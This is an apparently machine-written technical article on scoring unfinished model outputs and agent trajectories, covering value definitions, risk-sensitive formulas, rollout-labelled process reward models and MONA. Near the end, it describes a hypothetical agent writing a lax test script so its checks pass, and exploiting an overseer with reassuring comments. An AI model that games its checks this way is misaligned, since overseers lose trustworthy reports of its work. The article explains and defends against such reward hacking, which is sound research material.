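# Judging unfinished behavior by assuming how it will continue

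## Three ways to assume how a sequence will end

A half-written answer, a partial plan or the first few actions of a software agent has no outcome yet, so anyone who scores it has to assume something about the missing part. Suppose a company asks an agent built on a language model to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. By noon on Saturday, the agent has exported the records, counted the rows and opened a connection to the new system. All the records are safe, but the agent hasn't moved any of them yet. Three people read the log correctly but judge the agent's work differently. One engineer expects the agent to carry on the way it usually does and estimates a 90% chance of success. A second engineer considers whether a clean migration is still possible and concludes that it is. The manager responsible for the data considers how bad the result could be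 by Monday and wants the agent to stop.

The log up to noon is a prefix, the part of a text, plan or agent trajectory that exists so far. A continuation is everything that follows a prefix until the sequence ends. For a language model, the steps in a sequence are tokens (words and pieces of words). For an agent, they are actions, such as database commands, and the replies that come back. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token or action. Language models and the agents that run on them are policies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) arranges all the prefixes that can grow out of a prompt into a tree, with a node for every prefix and a leaf for every finished output. Scoring a prefix then means summarizing the leaves below it in one number.

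Each leaf, or finished sequence, first needs a reward, which is a number that rates it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a very simple scheme, giving zero at every step until the model emits its end-of-text marker and then one score for the whole sequence. The database job can work the same way. The agent gets no reward for a tidy export, only for the state of the records on Monday. The value of a prefix is a forecast of that final reward, and the three people reading the log forecast it differently.

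### Own-policy, best-case and worst-case value

Suppose the agent could be doing one of three things on Saturday morning. In A, it has started rewriting the records inside the old database. This is equally likely to end at 6, with everything converted and the old system gone, or at −6, with the records corrupted. In B, it is copying the records in small batches and leaving the originals alone. This always ends at 4, because the company has to pay for the old system a while longer. In C, it has queued one large copy with a switch-over at the end. This ends at 5 with probability 0.9 and at −1, with a day of downtime, with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented, though the endings for A and B come from a two-prefix example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* by Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025).

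The three values of a prefix are:

- V_own, the expected final reward if the policy continues as it normally would.
- V_best, the final reward if the continuation is the best one available.
- V_worst, the final reward if the continuation is the worst one in a stated set.

Under V_best, A ranks first with 6, followed by C with 5 and B with 4. Under V_own, C ranks first with 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4, followed by B with 4 and A with an average of 0. Under V_worst, B ranks first with 4, followed by C with −1 and A with −6. Each of the three mornings ranks first under one of the assumptions, and A moves from first to last even though the log is the same.

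For any prefix, V_worst ≤ V_own ≤ V_best, because an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it or higher than the largest. The difference between V_best and V_worst shows how much the prefix has left open. It is 12 for A, 6 for C and 0 for B, where the agent has in effect already settled the outcome.

The three values also change differently as the sequence grows. Rashid and colleagues use the fact that the best-case value of a prefix equals the largest best-case value among its one-token extensions. For the own-policy value, the corresponding identity in Mudgal and colleagues replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities. In plain text generation, V_best can therefore never rise, and it falls only when a token permanently rules out the best endings that were still possible. By the same reasoning, V_worst can never fall, and it rises only when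 a token rules out the worst endings. V_own rises when the policy makes a better choice than usual and falls when it makes a worse one, but on average it stays the same.

### When the environment is random as well

In plain text generation, each token the model emits is added to the prefix, and nothing else intervenes. A database agent also gets replies from servers, and those replies are partly random. V_own still works here without a new idea, because it can average over the agent's choices and the servers' replies together, but the best and worst cases become ambiguous.

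The even odds in A could come from the agent's choices or from chance. The agent may be about to choose between two ways of mapping the old columns to the new ones, only one of which is right. A better policy would choose the right one, so 6 is a fair measure of what an agent could achieve from here. Alternatively, the old server may crash during half of all long rewrites, whatever the agent does. In that case, the best expected result under any policy is 0, and an agent gets 6 only by luck.

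Reinforcement learning, the study of how to train policies from rewards, normally defines the optimal value without assuming good luck, by taking the maximum over the agent's actions and the average over the environment's responses. If A's risk comes from the server, A ranks last by this value, at 0. C ranks first, at 5 if its risk comes from the agent's choices and at 4.4 if it, like A's, comes from the server. The worst case also depends on how the environment is treated. It is lower if the agent does its worst and the hardware also fails at the worst moment than if the agent does its worst on ordinary hardware. The ordering of the three values holds under either reading, but one of the facts about growing sequences does not hold under both, because the best the agent can expect from A rises from 0 to 6 once the server has survived the rewrite.

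A best-case or worst-case score for an agent with tools therefore means little until its author has said who controls which steps.

### One formula that joins the three

V_worst, V_own and V_best are three points on a single curve:

V_λ = (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

A prefix can be scored by (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the final reward, the expectation E runs over the policy's continuations, and λ is a number that the evaluator picks. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on this quantity and states that it approaches the highest reward as λ goes to plus infinity, the mean as λ goes to zero, and the lowest reward as λ goes to minus infinity. With a positive λ, the exponential stretches the differences among high rewards so that they dominate the average, and the logarithm then brings the result back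 to the scale of the rewards. For λ close to zero, the score is approximately the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, so a wide spread of outcomes raises a prefix's score when λ is positive and lowers it when λ is negative.

On the three mornings it gives:

| Prefix | λ → −∞ (V_worst) | λ = −1 | λ → 0 (V_own) | λ = 1 | λ → +∞ (V_best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −5.31 | 0 | 5.31 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
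| C | −1 | 1.28 | 4.4 | 4.89 | 5 |

λ doesn't have to be infinite to produce the extreme rankings. A already leads at λ = 1, and B leads at λ = −1. C comes first only when λ is between about −0.18 and 0.59, a rather narrow band around the plain average that is narrower on the cautious side. These thresholds depend on the units of the reward, so if the company multiplied all its scores by ten, it would have to divide λ by ten to get the same rankings.

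*Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) applies the formula to losses instead of rewards, under its finance name, the entropic risk measure, and restates it in a more intuitive form. In this form, V_λ is the highest average obtainable by changing the odds of the endings, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the policy's real odds. The penalty is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For A at λ = 1, turning a fair coin into a near-certain 6 incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which leaves 6 − 0.69 = 5.31. For C, turning a 90 percent chance into near certainty incurs a penalty of only 0.11, which leaves 4.89. With a negative λ, the odds are changed to lower the average instead. At λ = −1, the most damaging change for C raises the weight of the bad ending from 0.1 to 0.98, which is why a prefix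 with a mean of 4.4 scores 1.28.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the identity for policies. There the formula gives the highest reward that any policy could reach, minus a penalty for straying from the policy that produced the data. This makes a positive λ a kind of compromise assumption: the continuation will be better than usual, but only as much better as the penalty allows. (The letter β is a trap in this literature. Jiang and colleagues write β for λ, so a large β means nearly the maximum, whereas Zhang writes β for 1/λ, so a large β means nearly the mean.)

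The formula can also be computed one token at a time, from the leaves of the tree upward, as the maximum and the average can. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) score each prefix with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over all its possible continuations, and show that a single backward pass from the leaves computes this score. Their version also raises the model's probabilities to a power, and it equals V_λ when that power is 1.

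This formula has the same problem with luck as V_best. Applied to whole trajectories, it changes the odds of a server crash as well as those of the agent's choices. Zhang warns that this can alter outcomes the policy does not control, and gives a counterexample in which the agent has only one action available. A is also a counterexample if the server causes the crash. The agent then has no choices left and an expected value of 0, but at λ = 1 the formula returns 5.31. The solution is to calculate the value step by step, using a plain average over the environment's responses and the exponential formula only over the agent's choices. This version gives A a value of 0, and it approaches the ordinary optimal value as λ grows.

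The uncorrected version is also harder to learn. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes it as risk-seeking and notes that the number of samples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the horizon, the number of further steps that matter. For the step-by-step version, the number of samples grows only polynomially. This is partly intuitive, since learning a score that depends on rare lucky outcomes requires enough data to include them.

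### Passing, failing and repeated rollouts

Many tasks have only two outcomes, pass or fail. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, V_own is the probability p that the policy passes from this prefix. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) proves this in a short lemma. The literal extremes are close to useless here, because V_best is 1 for every prefix that has any chance of passing and V_worst is 0 for every prefix that isn't certain to pass.

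Sampling gives softer versions. Let the policy finish the same prefix K times, independently. Each finish is one rollout. Then:

- the probability that at least one of the K rollouts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^K
- the probability that all K pass is p^K

At K = 1, the one-of-K and all-of-K scores both equal p. As K grows, the one-of-K score rises toward V_best and the all-of-K score falls toward V_worst, much as V_λ does when λ moves above or below zero. With p = 0.5 and K = 10, the scores are 0.999 and 0.001. *CurveRL* (2026) derives a pass-or-fail form of the exponential formula: (1/λ) log(1 − p + p·exp(λ)). For a prefix with p = 0.1, it gives 0.55 at λ = 5 and 0.02 at λ = −5.

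All of these scores rise whenever p rises, so if outcomes only pass or fail, a one-of-K score and an all-of-K score always agree on which of two prefixes is better. Similarly, Papagiannis and colleagues observe that in decoding with fixed limits on diversity and plausibility, the same sampler maximizes one-of-K success for every K. The reversals among A, B and C depend on graded rewards.

The choice of score affects which side of a threshold a prefix falls on, even for pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose a rule stops the agent whenever its score falls below one half. With an all-of-ten score, the rule stops an agent that would succeed nine times in ten, because its score is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With a one-of-ten score, the rule lets an agent continue that would fail nine times in ten, because its score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

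For graded rewards, the natural counterparts are the average highest and average lowest reward among K rollouts. Jiang and colleagues define one-of-K success as an expected maximum, which covers both pass/fail and graded rewards. Of the three mornings, C has the best average highest reward until K reaches 4, when A overtakes it with 5.25. B overtakes C on average lowest reward at K = 2, where C's average is 3.86. Small samples can still make a prefix look better than it is. In about 35 percent of cases, all ten rollouts of C end at 5, and an evaluator who looks only at those ten will not see that C can also end at −1.

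The two K-rollout formulas hold for one prefix at a time, so they can't be applied to an average over many tasks. Hariri and colleagues had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at its high effort setting, answer 3,600 graduate-level questions 80 times each. The prefix here is just the question. On average, 45.03 percent of the answers were correct. At least one of the 80 answers was correct for 81.94 percent of the questions, and all 80 were correct for 9.47 percent. If every question had the same p of 0.45, the formulas would put these figures at almost 100 and almost 0 percent. But p varied widely between questions, and the model got 650 of them wrong every time and 341 right every time. An evaluator can't tell from a single average whether a system is mediocre at everything or excellent at half of its work and very bad at the rest.

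A one-of-K score also assumes that someone can recognize the successful rollout. In a separate test on 186 competition mathematics problems, Hariri and colleagues gave 80 answers per problem to an automatic verifier that had no access to the answer key. Across four sets of answers, the verifier picked a wrong answer on 8 to 16 percent of the problems even though a correct one was available. This gap is a reason to treat one-of-K as an upper limit on what a user will receive. The company with the database also can't run its migration ten times and keep the best result unless it has a copy of the whole system to practice on.

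### Which continuations count

V_best and V_worst are a maximum and a minimum over a set of continuations, and both can change a great deal depending on which continuations are included. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability. If every possible string counts as a continuation, almost any prefix can still end well. A botched proof can be followed by an apology and a correct proof, and an agent that has corrupted a database can go on to find a backup. V_best is then nearly the same for good and bad prefixes. So is V_worst, because almost any prefix can also end badly.

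In practice, the operator's settings shrink the set of possible continuations. Hariri and colleagues describe how common sampling rules discard unlikely tokens before the model draws the next one. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a target. Suppose C's bad ending depends on a single token with probability 0.1, and the operator sets the target at 0.9. Sampling then excludes the bad ending, so V_worst and V_own for C both become 5. C now beats B even for the most cautious manager, although the model itself hasn't changed. This result holds only while the setting stays in place.

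Length limits also matter, because an apology followed by a correct proof is no use if the model runs out of tokens before finishing the proof. On the competition problems, gpt-oss-20b at high effort hit a cap of 81,920 tokens in 16 percent of its answers. A best case that ignores the cap would assume endings for those answers that the system could not have produced.

Whether the ordering of the three values holds also depends on the set. V_worst ≤ V_own is guaranteed only if the stated set includes everything the policy might do. If V_worst is higher than the average, V_own, the set is incomplete. For example, if the manager's list of bad scenarios leaves out a failed switch-over, V_worst for C is 5 while V_own is still 4.4.

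The notation also needs care because papers use V* for different quantities. In reinforcement learning a star usually marks an optimum, but Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the expected reward when the base model, the unmodified model whose output their method steers, continues from the prefix. This is the base model's V_own. Hariri and colleagues likewise put a star on an average over rollouts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also stars an average, but adds a subscript to avoid confusion, and a footnote reserves plain V* for the maximum over continuations. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses V* for the exponential formula with a positive λ. On the scale of the final reward, "V* of prefix A" could therefore mean 0, 6 or, at λ = 1, 5.31.

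## Scoring a step by letting a model finish the work

When a program can check the final answer, an evaluator can estimate the value of a prefix by sampling endings and counting the correct ones. Most research on this method concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not only its final answer. Training one requires many labeled steps. Human graders can label them, but they are slow and expensive, so many developers use a completer instead.

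### Hard and soft labels

One problem in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A model's solution correctly divides by 3 to get 3,367 and then by 7 to get 481. It then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and ends with 3 + 481 = 484 instead of 3 + 37 = 40. To label the division by 7, the developer cuts the solution right after that step, has a completer finish it several times (usually eight), and counts how many of these completions, or rollouts, end at 40. The developer repeats this for every other step. At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80.

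The count can become a label in two ways. A soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does.

The soft label estimates the completer's V_own, so it describes the policy that wrote the prefix only if that policy also does the completing. The estimate is also rough. If the true chance of success is 0.5, a soft label from eight rollouts is off by 0.25 or more in 29 percent of cases.

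The hard label is a single draw of the one-of-K score with K = 8. A prefix from which the completer succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of being labeled 1, and a prefix from which it succeeds 5 percent of the time still has a 34 percent chance. So the hard label approximates V_best, as long as the set of continuations includes only endings that the completer produces fairly often.

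### Rollouts, judges and people

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team compared these labels with two alternatives. They labeled about 860,000 solutions twice, once with hard labels from rollouts and once with a judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which decided whether each step was correct. They trained one process reward model on each set of labels. They trained a third on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, a public collection of human step labels, and a fourth on Math-Shepherd, an older public collection of rollout labels.

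Two tests then compared all four models. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there is one, and a model has to find that step or classify the solution as error-free. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. In the other test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each process reward model picked one.

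| Source of labels | Samples | First wrong step (average F1) | Best of 8 (average accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Qwen | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels did best at finding the first wrong step, with less than a third of the data. If Math-Shepherd is excluded, the ranking reverses for picking answers. That reversal is weak evidence, because only one point separates the three models and all of them did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. A perfect picker would have scored 74.7.

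There is still good reason to expect something like it. Picking the best of eight rewards a model for choosing a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning behind it, and rollout labels are forecasts of the final answer. ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the correct answer through a wrong step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd found the wrong step in 3.8 percent of these, averaged over the four sources of problems, while the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent.

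The comparison also depends heavily on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, rollout labels gave the highest F1, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, rollout labels gave 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge. Much of this gap comes from error-free solutions. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on rollout labels accepted 41.3 percent of the fully correct solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1 percent.

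### Rescued errors and spoiled steps

A completer can reach the correct answer even after a wrong step. Given the false claim that 481 is prime, it may test the number again, find that it equals 13 × 37, and reach the correct answer, 40. If one rollout in eight does this, the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. In the example from Xie and colleagues, a process reward model trained on plain rollout labels gave the wrong step a score of 88.9 out of 100.

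A completer can also lower the score of a correct step by making a mistake later. In a second example, a subtraction in base 3, the solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, but the same reward model gave this step only 40.3 points.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined when completers place the first error too early or too late. It tested four small open models as completers on ProcessBench, comparing the first step from which all eight rollouts failed with the first step people had marked as wrong. The completers placed the error too early mainly on questions they seldom solved from scratch. Late placements by the stronger of two completers, a Qwen model, were concentrated on questions it usually solved, as one would expect if it was repairing mistakes.

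A more capable completer is therefore less likely to fail after a correct step, but more likely to reach the right answer despite a wrong one. This may be why larger completers don't reliably produce better labels. When Xie and colleagues checked hard labels against human ones, the F1 score was 0.52 with a 7-billion-parameter general model as the completer and 0.55 with a 14-billion or 32-billion one. Among models that specialize in mathematics, a 1.5-billion base model reached 0.70 and a 7-billion one reached 0.67.

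Both errors come from treating V_own, which is a forecast, as a judgment of the step. The forecast itself is right in both cases. If the completer is going to do the rest of the work and always repairs a certain slip, the slip does no harm to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. They say that training a process reward model on rollout labels turns it partly into a value model.

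The distinction affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest makes sense for judgments of correctness, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Neither method makes sense for forecasts, because each forecast already accounts for the steps before it, and multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for models with rollout labels, while the opposite was true for human and judge labels.

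They also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Results on both tests got worse as the requirement rose, so the most lenient rule, one success in eight, worked best. A stricter rule moves the label from V_best toward V_worst. It catches more rescued errors, but it also marks many correct steps as wrong because the completer is unreliable.

The main remedy was consensus filtering, which kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions. The filtered set gave much better error detection than the full set of rollout labels and roughly matched the judge's labels with 40 percent of the data, but performance at picking the best of eight solutions hardly changed. Filtering probably helps because the two methods fail in different ways. A judge doesn't have to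 finish the solution, so it can't accidentally reach a correct answer from a wrong step, and rollouts can catch errors the judge overlooks.

Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on three million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were substantially better on the 1.5 million that survived the filter. This makes sense if the goal is to detect errors, because a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step trains the model to be less confident in that step. With hard labels and filtering, the final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6, finally above the majority vote. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3 and 69.3.

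Part of the improvement comes from the judge, which was ten times the size of the smaller model. When the researchers prompted o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to judge directly on ProcessBench, it scored 87.9. The 46.5 in the table comes from one judge and one way of training on its labels, and stronger judges might widen the lead over rollouts.

### Scoring the change in a second policy's chances

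A value forecast reflects both how good the prefix already was and how the latest step changed it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with beam search, a method that extends several prefixes at once and keeps those with the highest scores. In the example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker prefix. A search that ranks by the resulting value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

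The paper's solution is to reward progress as well as value. Let π be the policy that needs improving and μ the completer, which the paper calls a prover. V_π and V_μ are their own-policy values. The advantage of a step under μ is the change that the step makes to μ's chance of success:

A_μ = V_μ(prefix after the step) − V_μ(prefix before the step)

and the score for the step is

V_π(prefix after the step) + α · A_μ

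where α sets how much progress counts. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict A_μ, so that nobody has to run new rollouts at every step. Setlur and colleagues chose the form of the score first, and then asked which completer μ would make it useful.

A completer μ that solves the problem from every prefix can't be used to tell good steps from bad ones. V_μ is 1 before and after every step, so every step gets an advantage of zero, even one that merely restates the question. A completer that always fails also gives every step zero, because V_μ stays at 0. Using a strong completer's values instead of the changes in them is worse. When the researchers trained policies on those values, the policies learned to rephrase the question and never solve it, because a strong completer can succeed from a rephrased question too.

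Choosing the policy itself, μ = π, is the obvious remaining option, but it adds nothing to training on outcomes, which already favors each step according to V_π after the step. With μ = π, the score is (1 + α) times V_π after the step, minus a constant that depends only on V_π before the step. That constant is the same for every step the policy could take at that point, so on average subtracting it has no effect on their probabilities. The resulting update has the same direction as in outcome-based training and is only larger, which a higher learning rate would also achieve.

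Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a useful completer from a lower bound on how much one training update improves the policy. First, A_μ has to vary a lot among the steps the policy might take, so that it separates good steps from bad. Second, A_μ must not disagree too strongly with the policy's own advantage, because a step that helps μ may be one that π can't follow up. Neither condition requires μ to be better than π.

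One simple way to build such a completer is to let the policy try K times and keep the best attempt. With a perfect checker, this best-of-K completer's chance of success equals the policy's one-of-K score. The numbers below, calculated from that score, show how much credit one helpful step gets under different completers.

| Policy's chance before → after the step | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
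|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

A large K gives a strong signal on prefixes that are nearly hopeless, but none on prefixes where the policy already succeeds fairly often. A small K has the reverse problem. A very large K has the same weakness as V_best, which assigns the same value to every prefix that can still succeed. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy, best-of-4 beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 as the completer at every beam size tested. Judging by the table, a larger K may work better on harder problems or with a weaker policy.

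A toy experiment shows the same result more clearly. The policy had to write a sequence of ten tokens containing a hidden pattern of five, and the researchers varied the strength of the completer. The progress term helped only when the completer was of medium strength. In that range, the policy reached perfect accuracy in 350 training rounds and needed about a tenth as many samples as outcome-only training.

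The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The researchers compared beam search on the new score with the standard method of sampling complete answers and letting an outcome reward model, which scores only finished solutions, pick one. Beam search was more than 8 percent more accurate. It also used less computation, though how much less is uncertain, because the paper's summary gives 1.5 to 5 times and its results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. It used 8 times less computation than beam search on V_π alone, a comparison that better isolates the contribution of the progress term. When the three models served as completers for one another, the best completer for the 27-billion-parameter model was the weaker 9-billion-parameter one.

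In training, the score raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model by 11 percent and that of the 9-billion-parameter model by 15 percent. Both gains were more than 7 percent above those of outcome-only training (more than 6 percent, according to the summary), and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy as outcome-only training. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better completer for both policies, even though each policy surpassed it within a few updates. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This fits the intended mechanism, because the progress term can credit a useful step in a failed solution, whereas outcome-only training penalizes every step equally.

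Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a good completer automatically as the policy changes.

### Correcting for the completer and the sample size

Later work still uses rollouts but tries to remove the errors they introduce. Ding and colleagues adjust labels for the completer's ability by dividing the share of successful rollouts by the completer's success rate on the same question from scratch and capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 40 percent of the time from scratch and 30 percent of the time from a given prefix, the label is 0.75 rather than 0.3. They use these soft labels only for the step where all rollouts first fail and the two steps before it, because the real error is most likely to be there if the rollouts place it too late. They use hard labels for the other steps. They also annotate only questions that the completer usually gets right.

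With 197,000 samples from three small completers, the corrected model reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on human labels. The gain came from the two easier sets of problems. The two models were level on Omni-MATH, and the model trained on human labels was ahead on OlympiadBench, 50.7 to 45.9. The correction made the model better at finding errors, but it still accepted only 47.8 percent of the fully correct solutions on OlympiadBench, compared with 87.3 percent for the model trained on human labels.

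Xie and colleagues deal with rescued errors directly by having a second language model read each successful rollout and check whether a later step explicitly retracts the step being evaluated. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3 with the same 128,000 solutions. To reduce the number of spoiled steps, they then revised the reward model's training data in several rounds, replacing a label with the model's own score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. This raised F1 further, to 57.4. The score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 points to 42.6 after the first correction and to 35.8 after the second.

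The second correction is riskier than the first, because a model that overrules its labels can also reinforce its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that it is safe once the first correction has removed most of the noise. Their results support this for the models they tested, which had at most 7 billion parameters. In the best-of-8 test, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.7 and then to 75.9, about the same as a majority vote at 75.8.

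A different weakness is that eight or sixteen rollouts are a small sample. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution for the chance of success instead of a single number. The distribution has a mean μ (here a probability, not a completer) and a concentration κ, and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). A step with a mean of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 if κ is 4 and 0.04 if κ is 99. The model is trained to assign a high probability to the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 rollouts, rather than to match the ratio 0.75 exactly.

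On mathematics problems with images, a selection rule that marks down answers with many uncertain steps improved best-of-16 accuracy over a standard process reward model by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The researchers also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling, which saved 17 to 34 percent of the tokens and slightly raised accuracy. Detection of wrong steps stayed about the same, as one would expect, because even a larger sample would not correct a biased completer. If the completer recovers from a particular error every time, the reward model will learn to give that error a high score with little uncertainty.

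Some methods use even fewer rollouts. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take solutions that the policy has already written and label every prefix with its solution's final result, 1 or 0. Each label amounts to a soft label from a single rollout. One such label is weak evidence about its prefix, but the reward model can average over many solutions with similar prefixes. With a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, this gave an F1 of 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 25.4 for an older method that uses the final result only to train a total score for the whole solution. Gao and colleagues note that the label depends on which policy continues the prefix, so they update the reward model with fresh solutions as the policy changes in training.

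### Measuring what a prefix adds

A high value can mean the problem is easy. *From Correctness to Utility* by Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) therefore measures the gain of a prefix, which is the completer's solve rate with the prefix minus its solve rate without it. If a completer solves a problem 70 percent of the time from scratch and 75 percent of the time after reading half a solution, the value of that half is 0.75 but its gain is 0.05. A negative gain means the completer would do better starting from scratch.

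They used six small models as completers, with eight rollouts each, and averaged the gains after putting them on a common scale. They built 280,000 comparisons from 20,000 solutions, each between prefixes of solutions to the same problem, and trained a reward model to predict which prefix had the higher average gain. Producing the labels took about one eighteenth of the computation they estimate for Math-Shepherd.

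In beam search with the largest budget, on a set of 500 competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 78.0 percent with the gain-based model and 66.0 percent with a model trained on values from the same pool of prefixes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy reached 73.6 and 53.0 percent, respectively. In reinforcement learning, adding the gain-based score to outcome-only training raised average accuracy from 55.21 to 58.09 percent, while adding the value-based score lowered it to 49.22 percent. When the researchers trained on process scores alone, the policies with the older types of score began to write longer and longer answers that scored well but were wrong more often. Training with the gain-based score stayed stable and reached 57.21 percent.

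It is less clear that the subtraction is responsible for the improvement over value-based scoring. The subtracted number, a completer's solve rate without a prefix, is the same for every prefix of a given problem, so for any one completer, the prefix with the higher gain always has the higher value too. The subtraction affects the training data only through how Zhou and colleagues scale each completer's gains. The improvement more plausibly comes from using six completers instead of one and from learning comparisons instead of absolute numbers. Gain is still useful when an evaluator has to compare prefixes from different problems, or decide whether to continue from a prefix at all.

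One of their smaller experiments tested the choice of completer more directly. They trained one version of the reward model that gave the most weight to weak completers and another that gave the most weight to strong ones. The first worked better for the Llama policy, and the second worked better for a stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Completers with similar solve rates also agreed more about individual prefixes. Both findings suggest that a forecast is most useful when the completer is about as capable as the policy that will actually continue. Setlur and colleagues' results with weak completers do not really contradict this, because their score already includes the policy's own value and uses the completer only to add contrast.

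### An overseer's forecast instead of the outcome

All of these methods depend on the final check being reliable. An agent in a long task may be able to influence that check, in which case a rollout that ends well is no longer evidence of good work. Suppose the agent with the customer database first writes a script that will test the copied records, then copies them, and earns a reward if the script reports no errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to the first step. A lax script makes the reward more likely, so the agent learns to write lax scripts. Rollout labeling would also wrongly give a lax script a high score, because most continuations after it end with a passing test.

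In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed a training method in which later events don't change the reward for an earlier action. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximizes this sum for each action separately. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps toward a distant goal, but only because the overseer considers them useful.

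In the example, the script's reward is now the overseer's approval of it when the agent writes it. The method doesn't depend on the overseer noticing that the script is lax. An overseer who can't tell a lax script from a strict one approves of both equally, so training doesn't favor the lax one. The main benefit that Farquhar and colleagues report is that the method can prevent multi-step reward hacking even if nobody can detect it. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns reward through a plan that its designers didn't want. They tested the method in two-step tasks with language models, which represented delegated oversight and hidden reasoning, and in longer tasks in a simple grid world, which represented sensor tampering.

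Approval has the same form as the advantage in Setlur and colleagues' method. Both measure how much one step changes a forecast, and both credit that change only to that step. But Setlur and colleagues add this advantage to the value under the policy, which depends on the final outcome, and their completer's forecasts also come from outcomes. A faulty final check therefore corrupts both parts of the score.

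The overseer must also base its approval on its own understanding of the action. If it ran accurate simulations of the agent to the end and approved whatever led to good-looking results, its approval would be an estimate of V_own under the faulty check, and lax scripts would again be rewarded.

The drawback is that the agent's long-range planning can be only about as good as the overseer's. If an unusual first step would work very well for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, the overseer doesn't approve it and the agent doesn't learn it. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah present this limit as the aim, describing agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. An agent can also still exploit the overseer within a single step, for instance by filling a bad script with reassuring comments. *MONA* accepts this tradeoff on the grounds that single-step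 reward hacking is easier to address than a plan spread over many steps.

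## Choosing tokens by their predicted ending in guided decoding

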